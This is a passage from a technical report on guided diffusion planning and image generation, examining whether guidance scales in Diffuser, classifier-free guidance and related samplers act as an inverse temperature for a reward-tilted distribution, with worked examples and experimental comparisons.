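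Lu and colleagues treat s and β as separate settings that engineers can tune together. Varying β alone was enough to reach the desired distribution in their two-dimensional tests, but in image generation and reinforcement learning they also needed a larger s. They hypothesize that the guide network lacks the capacity to represent the steeper function that a large β requires, so its gradients are too weak and s amplifies them. If so, the best s in practice depends partly on how badly the guide fits, and a value above 1 need not mean a colder target.

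### Regressing the mean return

Most planners do not have the exact guide. Diffuser's guide is trained to predict return by minimizing squared error, and the best predictor under that loss is the mean return E[R | xₜ], the first term of the expansion above. Multiplying it by s gives s·E[R | xₜ], but exact guidance with β = s requires log E[exp(sR) | xₜ].

The logarithm is never smaller than s times the mean, and the difference can reverse the ranking of two plans. Suppose one noisy plan is certain to finish with return 1, while another has a 40 per cent chance of finishing with return 2 and otherwise finishes with 0. At β = 2, the mean-return guide scores them 2 and 1.6, while the exact guide scores them 2 and 3.1. The second plan wins under the exact guide because a tilted distribution weights a return of 2 so heavily that a 40 per cent chance of it outscores a certain return of 1.

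When the return can only be 0 or 1, the effect on finished plans has an exact formula. Let p be the share of good plans under the prior, and let J(xₜ) be the probability that the current noisy plan will turn out good, which is also its mean return. Without guidance, J wanders up and down with no drift, since today's probability has to equal the average of tomorrow's. The fresh noise in one step gives J a variance of Σ|∇J|², and the guidance shift sΣ∇J raises J by sΣ|∇J|² on average. The drift is therefore always s times the variance. J performs a random walk with a steady upward push, from p until it reaches 0 or 1, and the standard formula for a gambler's ruin gives its chance of ending at 1:

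P(good) = (1 − e^(−2sp)) / (1 − e^(−2s))

The formula assumes many small steps, fresh noise at each step and a perfectly trained guide. The tilted distribution, by comparison, gives good plans the probability p·e^β / (1 − p + p·e^β).

In the pillar example p is one half, and both expressions reduce to 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Setting s = 2 does make the robot go right 88 times in 100, despite the wrong guidance at most of the steps along the way, because the errors cancel. They stop cancelling when good plans are rare. Suppose only one demonstrator in a hundred passed the pillar on the right:

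| s or β | Right-hand plans, tilted distribution | Right-hand plans, mean-return guide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 18.1% |

The mean-return guide needs a scale s of about 46 to match the tilted distribution at β = 5. For a rare plan, the guide multiplies the prior probability by roughly 2s, while the tilt multiplies it by up to e^β. The right conversion from s to β therefore depends on how rare good plans were in the data, so no fixed conversion can work for all tasks.

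Multiplying an exact guide introduces error. In the same random walk, doubling the exact guidance for β = 2.5 makes the robot go right 27 per cent of the time, whereas the correct figure for β = 5 is 60 per cent.

Mean regression is still used, however. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes a guide for image generators that joins the early layers of a diffusion model to the late layers of a reward model. The paper regresses the mean because this made training more stable, and justifies the choice by noting that the mean and the exact logarithm match to leading order in the size of the reward. That approximation holds when β is small, but the table shows how quickly it can fail as β grows when a good plan is rare.

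### Scoring the predicted clean plan

A simpler method needs no guide for noisy plans. The diffusion model predicts the clean plan from the noisy one, so the sampler can evaluate the ordinary return function on that prediction and follow its gradient. The best-known version, diffusion posterior sampling, replaces the expected return, E[R(x₀) | xₜ], with the return of the expected clean plan, R(E[x₀ | xₜ]).

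The average of several good plans can be a bad plan. At a noisy value of 0, the predicted path is 0, which runs into the pillar. If a collision subtracts 10 points, this method scores the noisy plan at −10, although neither path that could result from it hits anything.

Lu and colleagues derive the mean-return guide from exact guidance by linearizing the exponential, and then derive posterior sampling by linearizing the return function around the predicted plan. Both approximations are accurate only near the end of denoising. In their two-dimensional and reinforcement-learning tests, exact guidance did best, followed by the mean-return guide and then posterior sampling. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* also describes the error of posterior sampling as substantial at high noise.

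### Averaging a few samples

A sampler can also estimate the expectation directly. From the current noisy plan, it generates k finished plans, averages exp(βR) over them, and follows the gradient of the logarithm of that average. The result approaches exact guidance as k grows, but the sampler has to denoise a new batch of k plans at every step. Holderrieth and colleagues reduce this computation with a faster way to draw finished samples from a noisy one, using the pretrained model without further training.

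With few samples the estimate is biased low, because the logarithm of a sample average is, in expectation, below the logarithm of the true mean. With one sample (k = 1), the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves βR. If the return is smooth, the expected gradient is then β times the gradient of the mean return, which is what a perfectly trained Diffuser guide supplies. An analysis of the one-sample method therefore applies to Diffuser's guide too.

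*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) gives such an analysis for a case that can be solved completely. The prior is Gaussian, and the return, R(x) = −|x − a|², falls off quadratically from a best point a. In a single direction where the prior has mean μ and variance V, the tilted distribution is also Gaussian, and its mean lies part of the way from μ to a. The pull is the fraction of the distance from μ to a that the mean has moved, so a pull of 1 puts the mean at a.

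| Guidance and sampler | Pull | Pull at βV = 1 | Variance, as a fraction of V | Fraction at βV = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2βV / (1 + 2βV) | 0.67 | 1 / (1 + 2βV) | 0.33 |
| One sample, deterministic | √(πβV)·e^(−βV)·erfi(√(βV)) | 1.08 | e^(−2βV) | 0.14 |
| Mean return, fresh noise | 1 − e^(−2βV) | 0.86 | (1 − e^(−4βV)) / (4βV) | 0.25 |

Here erfi is the imaginary error function, (2/√π) times the integral of exp(u²) from 0 to its argument. The first two rows are Dandapanthula and Boffi's results for a deterministic sampler, which starts from random noise and adds none afterwards. The last row comes from solving the same linear equations for a sampler like Diffuser's, which adds fresh noise at every step.

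At βV = 1, the one-sample method moves the mean past the best point, with a pull of 1.08, and leaves a variance of 0.14V, less than half of what the tilt calls for. Exact guidance can't produce this result at any inverse temperature, because its pull is always below 1 and equals 1 minus the remaining fraction of the variance. To reach a variance of 0.14V, exact guidance would need βV = 3.2, and its pull would then be 0.86.

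Fresh noise removes the overshoot, but the guidance scale still doesn't equal the inverse temperature. A pull of 0.86 corresponds to an inverse temperature 3.2 times the nominal one, while a variance of 0.25V corresponds to only 1.5 times the nominal one. A planner like this has no single effective β, because the value depends on whether one measures the centre of its plans or their spread.

Dandapanthula and Boffi describe the excess as reward hacking, the pursuit of reward at the expense of fidelity to the prior. Earlier researchers attributed it to complicated reward models or biases in training. In Dandapanthula and Boffi's example, the prior and the reward are both known perfectly, so the guidance must be the cause.

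The mean-return guide is too strong in this example and too weak when good plans are rare. The second term of the expansion, (β²/2)·Var(R | xₜ), explains both errors. As a plan approaches the peak of a quadratic reward, its possible returns vary less, so this term pushes away from the peak and makes the exact guidance weaker than the mean-return guidance. When a rare good plan first becomes a real possibility, the possible returns vary more, so the term pushes toward that plan.

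Using more samples improves the output slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the outputs of the k-sample and one-sample methods differ by at most a constant times √(log k), measured by the farthest that any point would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The factor √(log k) is 1.4 for 8 samples and 2.6 for 1,000. This is an upper limit, so the actual improvement may be smaller. If the one-sample output is far from the correct distribution, removing the error takes exponentially many samples, but removing a small error may not.

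### Damping the scale

In the Gaussian case the correction is simple. Let m be the mean of the finished plan given xₜ, and let Vₜ be its variance. Up to constants, the mean-return guide is −β(m − a)², and the exact guide is the same expression divided by 1 + 2βVₜ. Dandapanthula and Boffi therefore replace the constant scale with

βₜ = β / (1 + 2βVₜ)

At βV = 1, guidance starts at a third of its nominal strength, when all of the variance is still undecided, and rises to full strength as Vₜ falls to zero. A lower constant scale doesn't have the same effect. With the deterministic sampler, a scale of 0.55 gives the correct variance but a pull of 0.77 instead of 0.67.

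The schedule is exact only if the prior is Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. For other priors, Dandapanthula and Boffi treat that variance as a tunable parameter. They tested the schedule on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, using a reward for blueness. Undamped guidance washed the orange out of a fox's fur, while damped guidance turned the sweater and background blue and left the fox orange. Across their image experiments, damping controlled reward hacking at least as well as averaging eight samples, with an eighth of the computation per step. Most of these experiments compare individual images, and they don't show that the images follow the tilted distribution.

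Practical samplers often have another error that partly offsets the excess from using few samples. The theory behind the sample average requires a finished plan to be independent of the noise it started from, and this independence requires a noise level that grows without limit at the start of sampling. Samplers with less noise shift the mean too little and leave too much variance. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that no practical choice of noise makes the two errors cancel exactly.

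### Choosing between separate groups of plans

So far the Gaussian example has had a single cluster of plans. Dandapanthula and Boffi also consider a prior with two equal bumps, at −μ and +μ, and a return that is 0 on the positive side and −R on the negative side. This is the pillar example with some variation around each path. They compare the probability that the finished sample lands on the better side:

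| Method | Probability of the better side |
|---|---|
| Exact guidance | 1 / (1 + e^(−βR)) |
| Guidance from k samples, for any finite k | 1/2 |
| Best of n guided samples | 1 − 2^(−n) |

The k-sample method's success rate stays at one half however large β or R becomes. The method differentiates the return at finished plans, but the return is a step function, which is flat everywhere except at the step, so the gradient is zero. Generating n plans and keeping the best succeeds unless all n land on the wrong side of the step. With three plans the success rate is 87.5 per cent, about the same as exact guidance at βR = 2, and with ten it is 99.9 per cent.

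In this example, best-of-n has an effective inverse temperature β, given by βR = ln(2ⁿ − 1). The right-hand side depends only on the number of plans, so best-of-n makes the same choice whether the better side's return is higher by 0.01 or by 100. The tilted distribution would barely favor the better side if the difference were 0.01.

The result at one half does not carry over to Diffuser, because the theorem applies to samplers that differentiate the return at finished plans. On this task, Diffuser's guide would learn the probability of finishing on the better side, which changes smoothly with the noisy plan even though the return jumps. The random-walk formula shows that following this probability works well when the two sides are equally common.

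For smooth rewards, the k-sample method isn't strictly stuck, but Dandapanthula and Boffi identify a related weakness. Finished samples drawn from a noisy plan mostly land in the group the plan is already heading toward. With one sample per step, a distant group therefore contributes almost nothing to the gradient, however high its return. Exact guidance weights each group by its exponentiated return, so it can move a plan from one group to another.

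### The same problem in classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance uses no return function, but its weight w also applies a power to an average. At each noise level, the probability of the condition y given a noisy plan is the average of p(y | x₀) over the plans that could emerge from it. This is the expectation in the exact guidance, with p(y | x₀) in place of exp(βR). At w = 1, the planner samples correctly from the plans that satisfy y. At w = 2, its target should be proportional to p(x₀)·p(y | x₀)², but the sampler squares the average of p(y | x₀) when it should average p(y | x₀)².

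A Gaussian example shows the size of the error. Suppose plans have variance 1 under the prior and 1/3 given y, with the same mean. At w = 2, the sharpened target has variance 0.20. With perfectly trained networks, a deterministic sampler produces 0.11 and a sampler that adds fresh noise produces 0.16. At w = 1, both produce 1/3. Above 1, then, the distribution depends on the sampler as well as the weight.

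The nominal weight is unreliable, according to published analyses. Kim (2026), in *VGAS*, credits Bradley and Nakkiran with showing that the effective temperature of classifier-free guidance differs from its nominal scale. Dandapanthula and Boffi cite Chidambaram and colleagues, who found that when the prior is a mixture of Gaussians, guidance can distort the share of samples each Gaussian receives. Galashov, Pokle and colleagues, in *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model*, report that a large constant weight can make images look much better while moving their distribution further from the intended one.

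Planners that condition on return, such as Decision Diffuser, have an additional problem. If a trajectory determines its return, and returns come in discrete levels, then p(y | x₀) is 1 for plans with the requested return and 0 for all others. Raising 1 or 0 to any positive power w leaves it unchanged, so the sharpened target does not depend on w, and w is not an inverse temperature even in the ideal case. Any effect of raising w from 1 to 1.8 must then come from the intermediate noise levels or from errors in the networks.

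### Results that restore an equivalence

Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, argue that a guidance scale can work as an inverse temperature after all. They start with two image generators, an original and a copy that reinforcement learning has tuned toward a reward with a KL penalty. Their sampler mixes the two scores:

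guided score = (1 − w)·original + w·tuned

This is the classifier-free mixture with the tuned model in place of the conditional one. Jin and colleagues conclude that the KL coefficient of the tuning is divided by w, and so the inverse temperature is multiplied by w. The version for the 2026 ICML conference still describes the two as mathematically equivalent.

The argument assumes that tuning has fully converged to the tilted distribution. It also assumes that the noise has gone to zero, because Jin and colleagues identify the target from the final moment of sampling. If tuning has converged, the difference between the two scores is the exact guidance for the β used in tuning, and w multiplies that difference. The equivalence therefore holds at w = 0 and w = 1, but fails at other values for the same reason that s and β generally differ.

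Jin and colleagues also ran a test, and the sampled distributions closely matched the predicted ones. The prior had a bump at −2.5 with 70 per cent of the probability and another at +2.5 with 30 per cent, and the reward was 0.1x with a KL coefficient of 0.3. This test is lenient because a linear reward causes no error within a Gaussian bump, so only the balance between the bumps can go wrong. If we shrink the bumps to points and use fresh noise, the random-walk argument gives the right-hand bump 92.3 per cent of the samples at w = 2, the same as a true doubling of β. The example with one good plan in a hundred, where the figures were 27 and 60 per cent, would have shown the difference between doubling w and doubling β.

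Kim's result concerns masked diffusion, which generates sequences such as DNA by starting with every position hidden and revealing the positions over many steps. The sampler combines two ways of using the reward. A guidance term with scale γ changes the probabilities of the symbols about to appear. The sampler also runs many sequences in parallel and, after each step, copies or drops each one with weight exp(increase in estimated reward / α), where α is a selection temperature. Kim shows that the surviving sequences follow a tilted version of the prior with inverse temperature

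κγ + 1/α

up to an error factor. The number κ measures how strongly the guidance estimate passes on the gradient of the reward.

The proof assumes that the guidance estimate is on average close to a fixed multiple of the reward's gradient, that the gradient changes smoothly, and that the estimate is bounded. Its weak point is the bound on the error factor. When γ is small, this bound and the guidance term κγ are both proportional to γ, but only the bound grows with the length of the sequence, so for a long sequence the permitted error could be larger than the effect. Kim acknowledges that the bound supports the form of the relation without guaranteeing a small relative error, and that it does not predict κ. An engineer would have to measure the effective temperature for each model and reward.

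The proposition also requires a fixed α. Kim's recommended sampler adjusts α at every step to the spread of the rewards. This improves results but makes a sequence's weight depend on its whole history, so the final sequences need not follow a tilt with any single temperature.

### Samplers that correct the error

Kim also proves that a small change to the weights removes the approximation. If the weights include the ratio of each step's unguided probability to its guided probability, the surviving sequences follow the tilted distribution with β = 1/α for every γ, provided there are enough parallel sequences. The guidance scale then affects how quickly the sampler finds good sequences, but not the temperature.

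Lu and colleagues correct the guide itself. They add noise to K clean samples and train the network to predict, from the noisy versions, each sample's share of the group's total exp(βR). With unlimited data and capacity, the trained network's gradient is the exact guidance, and s should be 1. Because β is part of the training targets, changing the temperature properly means training another guide. They also tried regressing exp(βR) directly, which is exact in principle, but the exponential made training unstable. In reinforcement learning, this usually did worse than regressing the plain mean.

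Galashov and colleagues keep the ordinary networks and instead learn the guidance weight as a function of the condition and of the noise levels before and after each step. This replaces the single guidance scale with a learned schedule, much as damping does. They train the weight to reduce the mismatch between guided samples and real ones, and extend the method to distributions tilted by a reward.

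Almost certainly, neither these methods nor any other can be both efficient and exact on every task. Dandapanthula and Boffi cite proofs by Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi that sampling exactly from a reward-tilted diffusion model is NP-hard even for some quadratic rewards.

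## What happens in experiments when the guidance scale is raised?

In most published experiments, performance improves as the guidance scale rises from zero, and on some tasks it falls again at high values. Researchers usually test each setting by running the system in a simulator and recording the reward it collects, so the results don't depend on the guide's estimate of return. But hardly anyone measures how far the guided behaviour has moved from the prior, and without that measurement, higher rewards aren't enough to show that the scale acts as an inverse temperature.

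### Diffuser's settings

The usual test for these planners is D4RL, a collection of recorded episodes from simulated robots. Its locomotion tasks combine three robots (Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah) with three kinds of log. A medium log comes from one mediocre controller, a medium-replay log from many mediocre controllers, and a medium-expert log from both mediocre and expert controllers. A score of 0 matches random actions, and 100 matches an expert.

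Janner and colleagues set Diffuser's scale to 0.1 on eight of these nine tasks and to 0.0001 on Hopper medium-expert. They also found that shorter plans need a lower scale. On HalfCheetah, for example, they used 0.001 after cutting the horizon from 32 time steps to 4. They give no scores for other scales, so these values don't show how performance changes as the scale is raised.

Differences in reward units can't explain the Hopper exception, because all three Hopper tasks use the same robot and reward. The tasks differ only in the logged data, and therefore in the prior and the guide. In the HalfCheetah example even the logged data is the same, but a shorter horizon needs a scale a hundred times lower. The scale alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard a planner pushes toward return. A planner at 0.0001 may be optimizing as hard as one at 0.1, depending on the logged data, the horizon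 and the guide.

Diffuser averages 77.5 on the nine tasks. Behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the recorded action in each state, averages 51.9. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of guidance, because the cloning scores, which Janner and colleagues took from another paper, come from a separate network rather than from Diffuser with a guidance scale of zero.

Cloning scores also vary widely between papers. Ki, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report a cloning average of 31.9 for the same nine tasks, possibly because their figures come from another version of the recordings. On Hopper medium-expert, they report a cloning score of 111.9, while Janner and colleagues report 52.5. Diffuser scores 103.3 on that task, which is 51 points above the lower cloning score and 9 below the higher one.

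Some of Diffuser's results come from runs without a return guide. It scored 58.7 on the tower-building task, where 100 is a perfect stack. In the mazes, where overwriting fixes the start and the goal, it averaged 119.5 and beat the reference expert. When Janner and colleagues used Diffuser only to predict the results of actions and let a conventional optimizer choose the actions, the combination did no better than random.

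### Why exact guidance needed a scale above 1

Lu and colleagues trained their guide to approximate the exact guidance, with β = 3 on every reinforcement-learning task. With a perfect guide, the right scale would have been 1. They tried six values of s on each task, from 1 to 10 for locomotion, and kept the best:

| Log | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | 5 | 3 | 2 |
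| Medium-replay | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Medium | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The experiments also included six AntMaze tasks, in which a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. The guidance scale s was set to values from 1 to 4 on these tasks, and the best value varied by task from one end of that range to the other. Across all fifteen tasks, only one did best at s = 1.

For each robot, the chosen scale was largest for the medium log and generally smallest for logs with expert episodes. This pattern fits the random-walk calculation, in which a given scale achieved less when good plans were rarer in the data. It also fits Lu and colleagues' hypothesis that the guide's gradients are too weak, since a steep preference for some behaviour may be harder for a network to represent when that behaviour is rare in its training data. The scores are consistent with both explanations. Two of the chosen scales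 were the largest that Lu and colleagues tried, so the true optimum may be higher in those cases.

Lu and colleagues' system averages 86.6 on locomotion. They list Diffuser at 75.3, slightly below the figure Janner and colleagues reported. Several differences between the two systems could explain the gap in scores. Lu and colleagues guide single actions using a learned estimate of all future reward, whereas Diffuser guides whole plans. They also chose the guidance scale s separately for each task by running the robot in the simulator, which an engineer who has only a log can't do.

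A comparison inside their own system tells us more about the guide. They kept the same model of recorded behaviour and the same reward estimate, and changed how the estimate influences the action:

| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Guide trained to approximate exact guidance | 86.6 | 78.3 |
| Best of 50 unguided actions | 76.9 | 63.0 |
| Guide trained on the mean, as in Diffuser | 68.0 | 46.4 |
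| Guide trained on the exponential | 58.1 | 24.5 |

The mean-trained guide did worse than picking the best of 50 unguided actions. But Lu and colleagues left the other settings unchanged when they swapped guides. If those settings include the guidance scale s, the mean-trained guide ran at scales that suited the other guide, and the table makes it look weaker than it is.

### A weight with known reference points

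*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner experiment with CFGRL, a method that applies classifier-free guidance to single actions instead of whole plans. The guidance is conditioned on a label that marks good actions. The weight w is used only at test time, so every point in a sweep uses the same trained network.

For a state s and an action a, CFGRL's ideal target is

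π_w(a | s) ∝ p(a | s)·f(A(s, a))^w

Here p(a | s) is the recorded behaviour. The advantage A(s, a) is how much more future reward the action brings than the average recorded action in that state. The function f can be any non-negative function that never decreases. If f is the exponential, w is an inverse temperature.

Frans and colleagues prove that every such policy collects at least as much reward as the recorded behaviour. Within a state, the weight f(A)^w and the expected reward both rise with the advantage, so weighting the actions this way cannot lower the average expected reward. A standard theorem extends this result from single states to whole episodes.

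The theorem compares each value of w with the recorded behaviour, but not a large w with a smaller one. Suppose a robot chooses between two corridors, and the recordings contain both equally often. The left corridor leads to a reward of 6. The right corridor leads to a room with two doors, one worth 10 and the other 0. The recorded robots took each door half the time, so the right corridor is worth 5 on average. Let f be the expected reward.

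| w | Chance of the left corridor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5 |
| 1 | 55% | 7.8 |
| 3 | 63% | 7.5 |
| 10 | 86% | 6.6 |

Any positive w makes the robot choose the good door every time. A larger w also sends it down the left corridor more often, because the advantage is calculated as if the robot will go back to its recorded behaviour in the next room. Reward falls as w rises above 1, even though the sampling and the advantages are perfect. Tilting whole trajectories avoids this problem because the weight depends on each complete trajectory's actual reward.

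### Cloning, conditioning and beyond

In the largest CFGRL experiment, the label is a goal. During training, the network is given a later state from the same episode and learns which actions the recorded controllers took on the way there. At w = 0, the system copies recorded behaviour regardless of the goal. At w = 1, it does ordinary goal-conditioned cloning, which by Bayes' rule already multiplies each action's probability by its chance of leading to the goal. At larger w, the multiplier is ideally that chance raised to the power w.

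Frans and colleagues tested 24 simulated tasks, seven of which the robot had to solve from camera images. They used w = 3 everywhere, so the gains don't depend on tuning the weight for each task. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Task | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 24 | 3 | 17 | 22 |
| pointmaze-giant | 0 | 4 | 30 |
| visual-cube-single | 1 | 13 | 37 |
| pointmaze-teleport | 0 | 46 | 41 |
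| visual-cube-double | 0 | 10 | 7 |

On average, most of the improvement comes from conditioning on the goal at all. Going from w = 1 to w = 3 adds less, but it helps on 17 tasks, hurts on three and makes no difference on four. The gains on pointmaze-giant and visual-cube-single are far larger than the variation between training runs. The three losses are small enough to be due to chance. On pointmaze-teleport, for example, performance falls by 5 points, while the standard deviation at w = 3 is 8 points.

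The random exits of that maze's teleporters may not fully explain the loss, because raising the guidance scale increased success from 24 to 35 per cent in a similar maze where the robot was a four-legged ant instead of a point.

Guidance caused a clearer loss on one task in a version with two policies, one that picks intermediate positions and another that moves toward them. Guiding both policies raised average success on the 17 tasks without cameras from 28 to 41 per cent, a larger gain than with a single policy. But on pointmaze-large, success fell from 75 to 57 per cent, a drop well outside the variation between runs.

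Frans and colleagues also tested more closely spaced values of w on those 17 tasks with the single policy. Performance generally improved as w increased, but on some tasks it declined beyond a certain point. They call this a divergence point and suggest that the policy has probably moved too far from the data. They didn't measure how far it had moved, so this suggestion is untested. The corridor example shows that performance can also decline when the robot takes only actions that are common in the data.

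A guidance weight of w = 3 worked reasonably well across mazes, robot arms and puzzles, while Diffuser's scale had to change a thousandfold between logs for the same robot. This is an advantage of w, which has no units of reward, but it doesn't make w a temperature.

### When the weight should make no difference

The strongest evidence on that point comes from another set of CFGRL experiments. A separate network estimates the advantage of each recorded action, and the action is labelled 1 if that estimate is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. As with Decision Diffuser's return condition, raising this label to the power w doesn't change it, so at every positive w the ideal policy is the recorded behaviour with the below-average actions removed.

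Frans and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that varying w still improved performance. They tried five weights between 1 and 3 on each of 17 tasks and kept the best. CFGRL had the highest or joint-highest average on 13 of them. One competitor, weighted regression, imitates recorded actions in proportion to their exponentiated advantage. It fixes its temperature during training, so it needs a new training run for every temperature, whereas CFGRL needed only one run for all the weights.

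If the target doesn't depend on w, then w must do something other than set a temperature. The noisy stages of sampling are one possible explanation for its effect. Suppose an action is a single number, and the recordings contain 0, 1 and 2 equally often. Action 0 is bad and the other two are good. The ideal policy chooses 1 and 2 half the time each, at any positive w.

Midway through denoising, when the noise has variance 1, a noisy action of 2 comes from a good action with probability 0.92. For a noisy action of 1, the probability is only 0.73, because it could easily be a noisy version of the bad action, 0. At w = 1, guidance weights the noisy 2 over the noisy 1 by a factor of 1.27, which is correct at this stage and leads to an even split at the end. At w = 3, that factor is cubed, to about 2.05, so the sampler is biased toward 2, the good action farther from the bad one.

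A higher weight can therefore make a robot stay further from bad actions without changing how strongly the target favours reward. This would improve performance whenever actions near the boundary are only slightly better than average, or when the network has mislabelled some of them. It could also worsen performance if, for instance, the best action is close to a bad one.

Imperfect networks may also contribute to the effect of raising w. Frans and colleagues compared their shared network with two separate networks, one for labelled and one for unlabelled predictions. The shared network performed better and generally degraded less at high guidance weights. Perfectly trained networks would make the same predictions under either design, so part of the response to w must come from how the networks generalize.

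### Recent planners and robots

Ki and colleagues tested a planner that draws N unguided plans and carries out the one with the highest return, as estimated by a learned model. They varied N. In a large maze, a single draw often missed the good routes. With 500 or 5,000 draws, the planner tended to select strange plans whose returns were overestimated. Across four groups of D4RL tasks, they found a trade-off between finding good plans and avoiding these errors.

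For this method, one can calculate the distance from the prior without an experiment. If no two plans tie, choosing the best of N gives a KL divergence of

ln N − (N − 1)/N

This distance is 0 nats for one plan, 5.2 for 500 and 7.5 for 5,000. The planner found its bad plans at a fairly modest distance, and all of them came from the unguided model. The diffusion model must therefore produce some plans unlike its training data, and selecting by estimated return finds them when the batch is large enough.

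Ki and colleagues' own method, Prior Guidance, generates a single plan and changes the random noise from which denoising starts. A small network is trained to produce starting noise that leads to high estimated return, with a penalty for departing from the usual Gaussian distribution. If denoising is deterministic and maps each starting noise to a different plan, the KL divergence between the noise distributions equals the divergence between the resulting plan distributions. Under that assumption they can calculate the penalty exactly, though they admit that the assumption fails in practice because the sampler takes a limited number of steps.

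In the Prior Guidance experiments, the weight on the KL penalty for departing from the prior ranged from 50 down to 0.001. A lower weight allows a larger departure, much as a higher β does. But the KL divergence is taken in the opposite direction from the one in the control problem behind the tilted distribution, so the penalty averages over plans from the prior rather than plans from the new planner. The optimum is therefore not an exponential tilt, and the reciprocal of the weight is not β. Prior Guidance averaged 84.6 on locomotion and 164.6 in mazes, while a comparable planner that picks the best plan from a batch scored 83.0 and 158.5.

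Evidence from a physical robot comes from Huang, Balim and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control*. They guided a trajectory diffusion planner for a four-legged robot with new objectives, such as using less energy or keeping its balance. Their stated target is the tilted distribution, restricted to plans that respect the robot's limits. They compared guidance with no guidance instead of sweeping the scale, and measured a penalty for each objective in 1,000 simulated environments:

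| Method | Energy penalty | Balance penalty | Joint-speed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unguided plan | 0.825 | 0.768 | 0.973 |
| Best of 100 unguided plans | 0.626 | 0.650 | 0.743 |
| One guided plan | 0.519 | 0.562 | 0.762 |
| Best of 100 guided plans | 0.482 | 0.551 | 0.684 |

Guiding one plan worked better than choosing from 100 unguided ones for energy and balance, and about as well for joint speed. Huang and colleagues also required the robot to follow its commanded speed and turning rate 97 per cent as well as it did without guidance. This prevents trivial solutions, such as saving energy by standing still, but it limits only one aspect of the change in behaviour. On the physical robot, guidance toward low energy use reduced consumption by 20 per cent on a long walk.

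A higher guidance scale doesn't always mean more optimization, because its effect depends on what the guide predicts. In *ReGuide*, Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues (2026) steer robot arms toward states that appeared in human demonstrations. Their scale multiplies a gradient, as Diffuser's does, but raising it pushes toward closer imitation. They switch guidance off when the predicted state is close to the demonstrations, where it could spoil a correct action, and when it is very far away, where they don't trust the gradient. Guidance combined with retraining on successful guided episodes multiplied success rates by 1.3 to 7.7 on four simulated tasks.

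### The missing distance

The studies differ in how much they reveal about the distance from the prior:

| Work | What varied | Outcome | Distance from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janner and colleagues | one scale per task, no sweep | reward in the simulator | none reported |
| Lu and colleagues | s from 1 to 10 | reward in the simulator | none reported |
| Frans and colleagues | w from 0 upward | success in the simulator | none reported |
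| Ki and colleagues | number of plans, penalty weight | reward in the simulator | follows from N, or from the starting noise |
| Huang and colleagues | guidance on or off | simulated penalties, physical trials | none reported |
| Lin and colleagues | guidance toward demonstrations | success in the simulator | distance to demonstrated states, used as a switch |

For a planner like Diffuser, an upper limit on the distance would cost almost nothing to record. Guidance moves only the mean of each step, by sΣ∇J, so the KL divergence between the guided and unguided versions of that step is

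½·s²·∇Jᵀ Σ ∇J

The planner already computes every quantity in this expression. Summing the expression over the denoising steps and averaging over many guided plans gives the divergence between the two sampling processes, and the divergence between the finished plans cannot exceed that total. Planners with scales of 0.1 and 0.0001 could then be compared in the same unit, nats. If a planner's return fell while this total was still small, the cause would probably not be that its plans had left the data, and an engineer could look for the fault in the guide instead.

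## What does the scale control when the environment is random?

A recorded trajectory reflects both the robot's choices and its luck. A robot chooses whether to step onto a wet tile, but chance partly determines whether it slips. The behaviour prior learns both from the log, and the tilt multiplies each trajectory's probability by exp(βR) without separating them. This raises the probability of plans in which the robot steps onto the tile and stays upright, even if most real steps onto wet tiles end in a fall. A larger β therefore strengthens the preference for high return but also makes lucky outcomes more common in the plans.

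### A sure payment and a gamble

Suppose a robot can take one of two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 1. Action B gives a reward of 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is 0.6. The log contains the two actions equally often, so imitating it gives an average reward of 0.80.

The prior covers three trajectories: A with probability 0.5, B with a win at 0.1, and B with a loss at 0.4. At β = 1, the weights exp(βR) are 2.72, 20.1 and 1. Multiplying them by the prior probabilities gives 1.36, 2.01 and 0.40, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 0.361, 0.533 and 0.106. The planner picks B 64 per cent of the time, and B wins in 83 per cent of the plans that contain it.

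The average return in these plans is 0.361 + 3 × 0.533 = 1.96. But the robot carries out only the action in the plan, and in the real environment the gamble still succeeds one time in five. The robot's actual average return is therefore 0.361 × 1 + 0.639 × 0.6 = 0.74, which is less than it would get from imitation.

| β | Probability of A | B's win rate in the plans | Return in the plans | Return delivered | Return delivered if each action is tilted by its expected return |
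|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.23 | 51% | 33% | 1.00 | 0.805 | 0.809 |
| 0.45 | 50% | 49% | 1.24 | 0.800 | 0.818 |
| 1 | 36% | 83% | 1.96 | 0.744 | 0.839 |
| 2 | 8% | 99% | 2.81 | 0.633 | 0.876 |
| 5 | 0.02% | over 99.9% | 3.00 | 0.600 | 0.952 |

The proof that return never falls as β rises still holds, but only for the return in the plans. The delivered return peaks at about 0.805 near β = 0.23, falls below the return from imitation once β passes about 0.45, and tends to 0.6 as the planner settles on B.

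A very small tilt does help. To first order in β, an action gains probability in proportion to how far its expected return exceeds the average, so luck averages out. The preference for luck appears at second order, and in this example it soon outweighs the benefit as β grows.

At β = 1, the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the prior is 0.63 nats. Changes in how often the robot picks each action account for 0.04 nats. The other 0.59 nats come from changing the odds of the gamble, which the robot can't do. In a random environment, an engineer who measured only the total would therefore greatly overestimate how much the robot's behaviour had changed.

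### Variance as a bonus
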